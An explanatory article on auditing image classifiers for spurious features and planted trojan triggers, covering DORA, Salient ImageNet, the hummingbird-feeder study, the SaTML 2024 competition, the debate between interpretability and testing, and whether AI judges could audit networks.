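With an atlas, a person still has to look through hundreds of pictures for something odd. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) automated part of this search in *DORA*. They reasoned that a unit detecting something irrelevant to the task, such as a watermark, will often behave unlike the other units in its layer.

DORA makes a few maximising inputs for each unit, feeds them back to the network and records the average activation of every unit in the layer. This gives one list of numbers per unit. The distance between two units depends on the angle θ between their lists:

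d = √((1 − cos θ) / 2)

Suppose a layer has only two units, A and B. A's images activate A at 10 and B at 8, and B's images activate A at 7 and B at 9. The lists (10, 8) and (7, 9) point in similar directions, and the distance between them is 0.12. If each unit's images activated only that unit, the distance would be 0.71. A standard outlier detector then picks out units unusually far from their neighbours, and a person looks at those units' images.

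Bykov and colleagues studied a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. One of the units their method picked out had maximising inputs with patterns like Chinese characters. To test whether the unit responds to such characters, they took ordinary images and made copies with random Chinese characters as watermarks. A randomly chosen watermarked image activated the unit more than a randomly chosen ordinary one 94% of the time. ImageNet has no class for watermarks, but earlier researchers had found that its "carton" photographs often carry Chinese ones. The network also tended to label the synthetic images for this unit and others in its group "carton", "swab" or "apron", among other classes.

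People often reuse such networks for other tasks. The team fine-tuned a DenseNet121 on chest X-rays and found that a unit for Latin text still detected text almost as well as before (81%, down from 84%). This is concerning because X-rays can carry printed marks that reveal where they were taken. But the test measured the unit's response to text and not its effect on a diagnosis. The next step would be to add text to an X-ray and see whether the diagnosis changes.

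A unit can be unusual without being faulty. Of six units that DORA picked out in a CLIP model, one responded to white backgrounds, and the others seemed to detect rare but natural things. DORA can also miss faults. It found the Latin text unit only after the team widened the search from 1% to 3.5% of the units. If half the units in a layer had learned to detect watermarks, none of them would stand out.

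The synthetic images were useful. In one of the team's examples, the maximising input for a CLIP unit showed a Star Wars theme. The ImageNet photographs that most activated the unit gave a misleading idea of what it detects, because ImageNet contains no pictures related to Star Wars.

### Sorting features into core and spurious

Finding one strange association does not show how common such associations are. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked crowd workers to judge 1,160 features, five for each of 232 ImageNet classes. They called a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to occur with the object but is not part of it.

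The features were single units near the output of a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which gives clearer images. For each class, the researchers chose the five units with the largest average contribution to the logit. Workers saw a definition of the class, the five photographs that most activated a unit, heatmaps of where it was active, and versions of the photographs altered to increase the activation. They then decided whether the unit responded to the main object, to a separate object or to the background.

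The changed photographs helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. In one case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it. Increasing the activation brought out the wires, which identified them as the feature.

A majority of workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, and these belonged to 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious. Singla and Feizi then checked whether an ordinary ResNet-50 relied on the same features by adding noise to the corresponding parts of photographs. The clearest case was "drake", a male duck. Without noise, the network labelled 95.4% of the photographs correctly. Adding noise to any core feature, such as the head, lowered this by at most 4.6 percentage points, while adding it to any spurious feature, such as the water, lowered it by at least 41.5.

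This is strong evidence that the network used the water, but it doesn't mean that every spurious feature is a fault. People also use context, and a duck-shaped object on a pond is more likely to be a duck than one on a shelf. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for harmful spurious features, which they define as those that are enough to produce the label when the object is absent.

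They divided the contributions to each class's logit into components, which are directions along which the training photographs of that class vary most. For each component, they made a synthetic image starting from plain grey:

z = g + arg max α(g + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ 30

Here g is the grey image, δ is the change to it, and α is the component's contribution to the logit. The limit on δ prevents the search from exaggerating the feature. The search starts from grey, so any bird in the resulting image was not carried over from a photograph. If the image for a "hummingbird" component shows a bird feeder and no bird, but the network still confidently classifies the image as a hummingbird, the feeder is probably a harmful feature.

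A machine-learning researcher looked at ten components for each of the 1,000 classes, together with photographs and heatmaps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained. The number depends on the criteria, and Neuhaus and colleagues report that the Salient ImageNet project used looser criteria and counted 630 in 357 classes.

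Photographs confirmed the suspicion that networks used feeders to recognise hummingbirds. About 15% of the training photographs for the class showed feeders, and another 15% showed parts of feeders. Four networks labelled photographs of feeders without birds "hummingbird", even when bees were on the feeder and "bee" was one of the available labels. The networks also labelled graffiti "freight car", eucalyptus leaves "koala" and fountains "fireboat".

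To compare networks, the team collected 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features, none of which showed the object itself. The score is the chance that a network gives a higher probability for the class to a real photograph of the object than to one of these, so 1 is perfect:

| Network | Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 with adversarial training | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 57.4% | 0.630 |
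| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | The larger ImageNet collection, then 1,000 classes | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-L CLIP | Two billion images with text, then 1,000 classes | 88.2% | 0.912 |
| EVA-G CLIP | Several large collections, then 1,000 classes | 89.8% | 0.919 |

More varied training data helped, partly because the larger ImageNet collection has separate classes for things like bird feeders. But all of these networks still had the problem. The scores do not show how often it occurs in practice, because the team kept only photographs that had fooled at least two of four chosen networks.

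The researchers also removed the positive contributions of the spurious components from the logit. For the ResNet50, this raised the score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.6 percentage points. Some of the new errors were on photographs for classes such as "puck", where the object was not visible after cropping. The network had previously classified these correctly from the surroundings alone, so the ordinary test had counted guesses as correct answers.

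Fur doesn't fit neatly into either group. It is part of nearly every dog, so most workers would probably call it a core feature, yet a network that relies on it fails on fur coats and hairless dogs. Sorting features by whether they belong to the object is a good way to find suspicious ones, but it does not replace asking where the network will be used and how much harm its errors would do.

### Faults planted on purpose

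These discoveries do not show how many faults people overlook, since nobody has a full list of a real network's faults. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting 12 trojans in a ResNet50, each with a trigger that makes the network give a chosen wrong label.

Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that produced the label "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as a jaguar pattern over the whole image, which produced "vizsla". The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which led the network to label many photographs containing one "cicada". An ordinary test set could not reveal the patch and style triggers, because it does not contain them.

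The team used nine methods to synthesise or find images that should reveal the triggers, and showed the ten best images from each to 100 people. Another 100 people saw images from all the methods. For each fault, participants picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The best single method gave 49% correct answers. Assuming people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it about 42% of the time. Inputs that maximise a feature showed no convincing sign of success when made with the Fourier method. Maximising the output for the target class worked better when a small network computed the image's colours instead. Images for units inside the classifier were less useful than images for its output. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger activates many units together, and that images for single units also show many things unrelated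 to the trigger.

The most successful methods came from research on attacks. They searched for a patch that changes the label when pasted into other photographs, so their objective was closer to what the trigger does. Combining all the methods gave the best results, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the methods revealed the style triggers.

Sixteen attribution methods did badly on an easier task, which was to locate a patch trigger in an image that already contained it. Most did little or no better than a program that marks edges.

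The 2024 contest that Tagade and Rumbelow entered used the same network. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that a team led by Yun set a new record on the 12 known faults with an improved generator of patches. The organisers also asked entrants to find four secret triggers by any means. The entrants had no list of options this time:

| Entry | Spoon, labelled "lawn mower" | Carrot, labelled "drum" | Chair, labelled "coho salmon" | Potted plant, labelled "punching bag" |
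|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and team | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore and team | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Two entries found all four planted faults. Nicolson found them without synthetic images, by measuring how strongly the network's outputs depended on a long list of words and comparing this with a normal network. Yun's team also compared the network with a normal one. This works well for planted faults but would not reveal the association between hummingbirds and feeders, because networks trained on ImageNet share it.

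The contest counts "boxing gloves" as a wrong guess because nobody planted it, but it may well be a real reason for the label "punching bag", one that the network learned from ordinary photographs. Someone deciding whether to use the network would want to know about such reasons as well as the planted ones.

These results probably overstate how well the methods find natural faults, because networks tend to learn planted associations unusually strongly. But they show that people can identify objects and patches that fool a network before seeing an example. Style triggers were still hard to find in 2024, which is a serious gap if textures matter as much to some networks as the conflicting images suggest.

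### Inspecting, simplifying or testing

Researchers disagree about what such inspection is good for. Carter and colleagues think that measurements such as accuracy show how a network behaves in particular situations but not why, and that looking inside can show where it does something unintended. Casper and colleagues defend inspection on the narrower ground that synthesised features can point to situations nobody thought to include in a test set. On this view, maximising inputs are one debugging tool among several, and their value depends on whether they lead to faults that people can confirm.

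Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects after-the-fact explanations of opaque models for decisions that can seriously harm people. Rudin argues that such explanations are likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that developers should build models that people can understand from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also distinguishes between high and low stakes. Machine learning developed through tasks such as recognising handwriting and choosing advertisements, where single errors matter little, but in a high-stakes decision even one error may be too many. The paper questions whether such decisions ever require an opaque model.

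This argument is strong when an understandable model is about as accurate as an opaque one. For images, results from the *FaCT* networks suggest that the loss of accuracy may be small. But an understandable model can still be unsound. The rule "if there is fur, answer dog" is clear, but it would label a fur coat as a dog. An understandable design removes doubt about what the network used, which makes its reason easier to criticise, but someone still has to check whether that reason is sound.

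Others put performance first. Casper and colleagues cite Maya Krishnan's 2020 article *Against interpretability* for the point that someone with suitable data may learn as much or more by testing the network on them. If the network almost never misses a dog in 10,000 photographs from the car's own camera, that is better evidence of safety than a pleasing synthetic picture of a snout. Most people also trust some tools, such as medicines, because of trial results, without a full explanation of how they work.

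Choosing the test data is difficult. Neuhaus and colleagues mention a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. The hospital is a useful clue if one treats more pneumonia patients than another, so tests with new X-rays from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem. It appeared when the detector was used at other hospitals. Someone who had seen that the detector relied on hospital markings could have predicted this and tested it on X-rays from elsewhere.

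Performance tests are therefore better evidence about the settings they cover, and inspection is most useful for deciding what else to test. The hummingbird study combined the two, since a synthetic image prompted its test on photographs.

### Could an AI judge replace the person?

Much of this work is repetitive, which makes it a natural task for another AI system. Casper and colleagues tried this by giving CLIP the same eight-way questions as their human participants, who did better and more consistently. Unlike CLIP, current models can plan and run experiments, as the agents MAIA and SAIA do, so this 2023 result is weak evidence about what an AI judge could do now.

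One person needed only 13 hours to look through every ImageNet class, so saving time is not yet a compelling reason to remove people from the simplest version of the task. It becomes one when somebody wants to judge every unit in a large network, or repeat the work each time a network changes.

A more serious problem is that the judge may make the same mistakes as the network. In the hummingbird study, the classifiers that started from CLIP also confused objects with their usual surroundings. An AI judge trained on similar photographs might accept the label "hummingbird" because the image contains a feeder. Adding a second judge helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Two judges that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones.

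One way to check the judge is to plant faults, so that the right answers are known. The share it finds, say 45 of 50, roughly measures how reliably it detects faults of that kind. The planted faults should include ones it is likely to overlook, such as plausible surroundings, as well as smiley faces. Its predictions can also be tested on photographs. If it predicts that a network will mistake empty feeders for hummingbirds, anyone can collect photographs of empty feeders and count how often the network makes that mistake. People can also examine a random sample of the features that the judge passed, since the ones it reported as faulty will not show what it missed.

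These checks work for claims about what the network used and how well a feature predicts the label, because someone can measure both. They don't test the judge's sense of what is acceptable, because the person who plants a fault has already decided that it is one. An AI judge could work out that a fur-based detector would miss about one dog in a hundred, and even recommend against using it in a car. To make that recommendation, it would need some figure for how bad a missed dog is compared with a needless stop, and the people responsible for the car have to supply that figure or agree to it.
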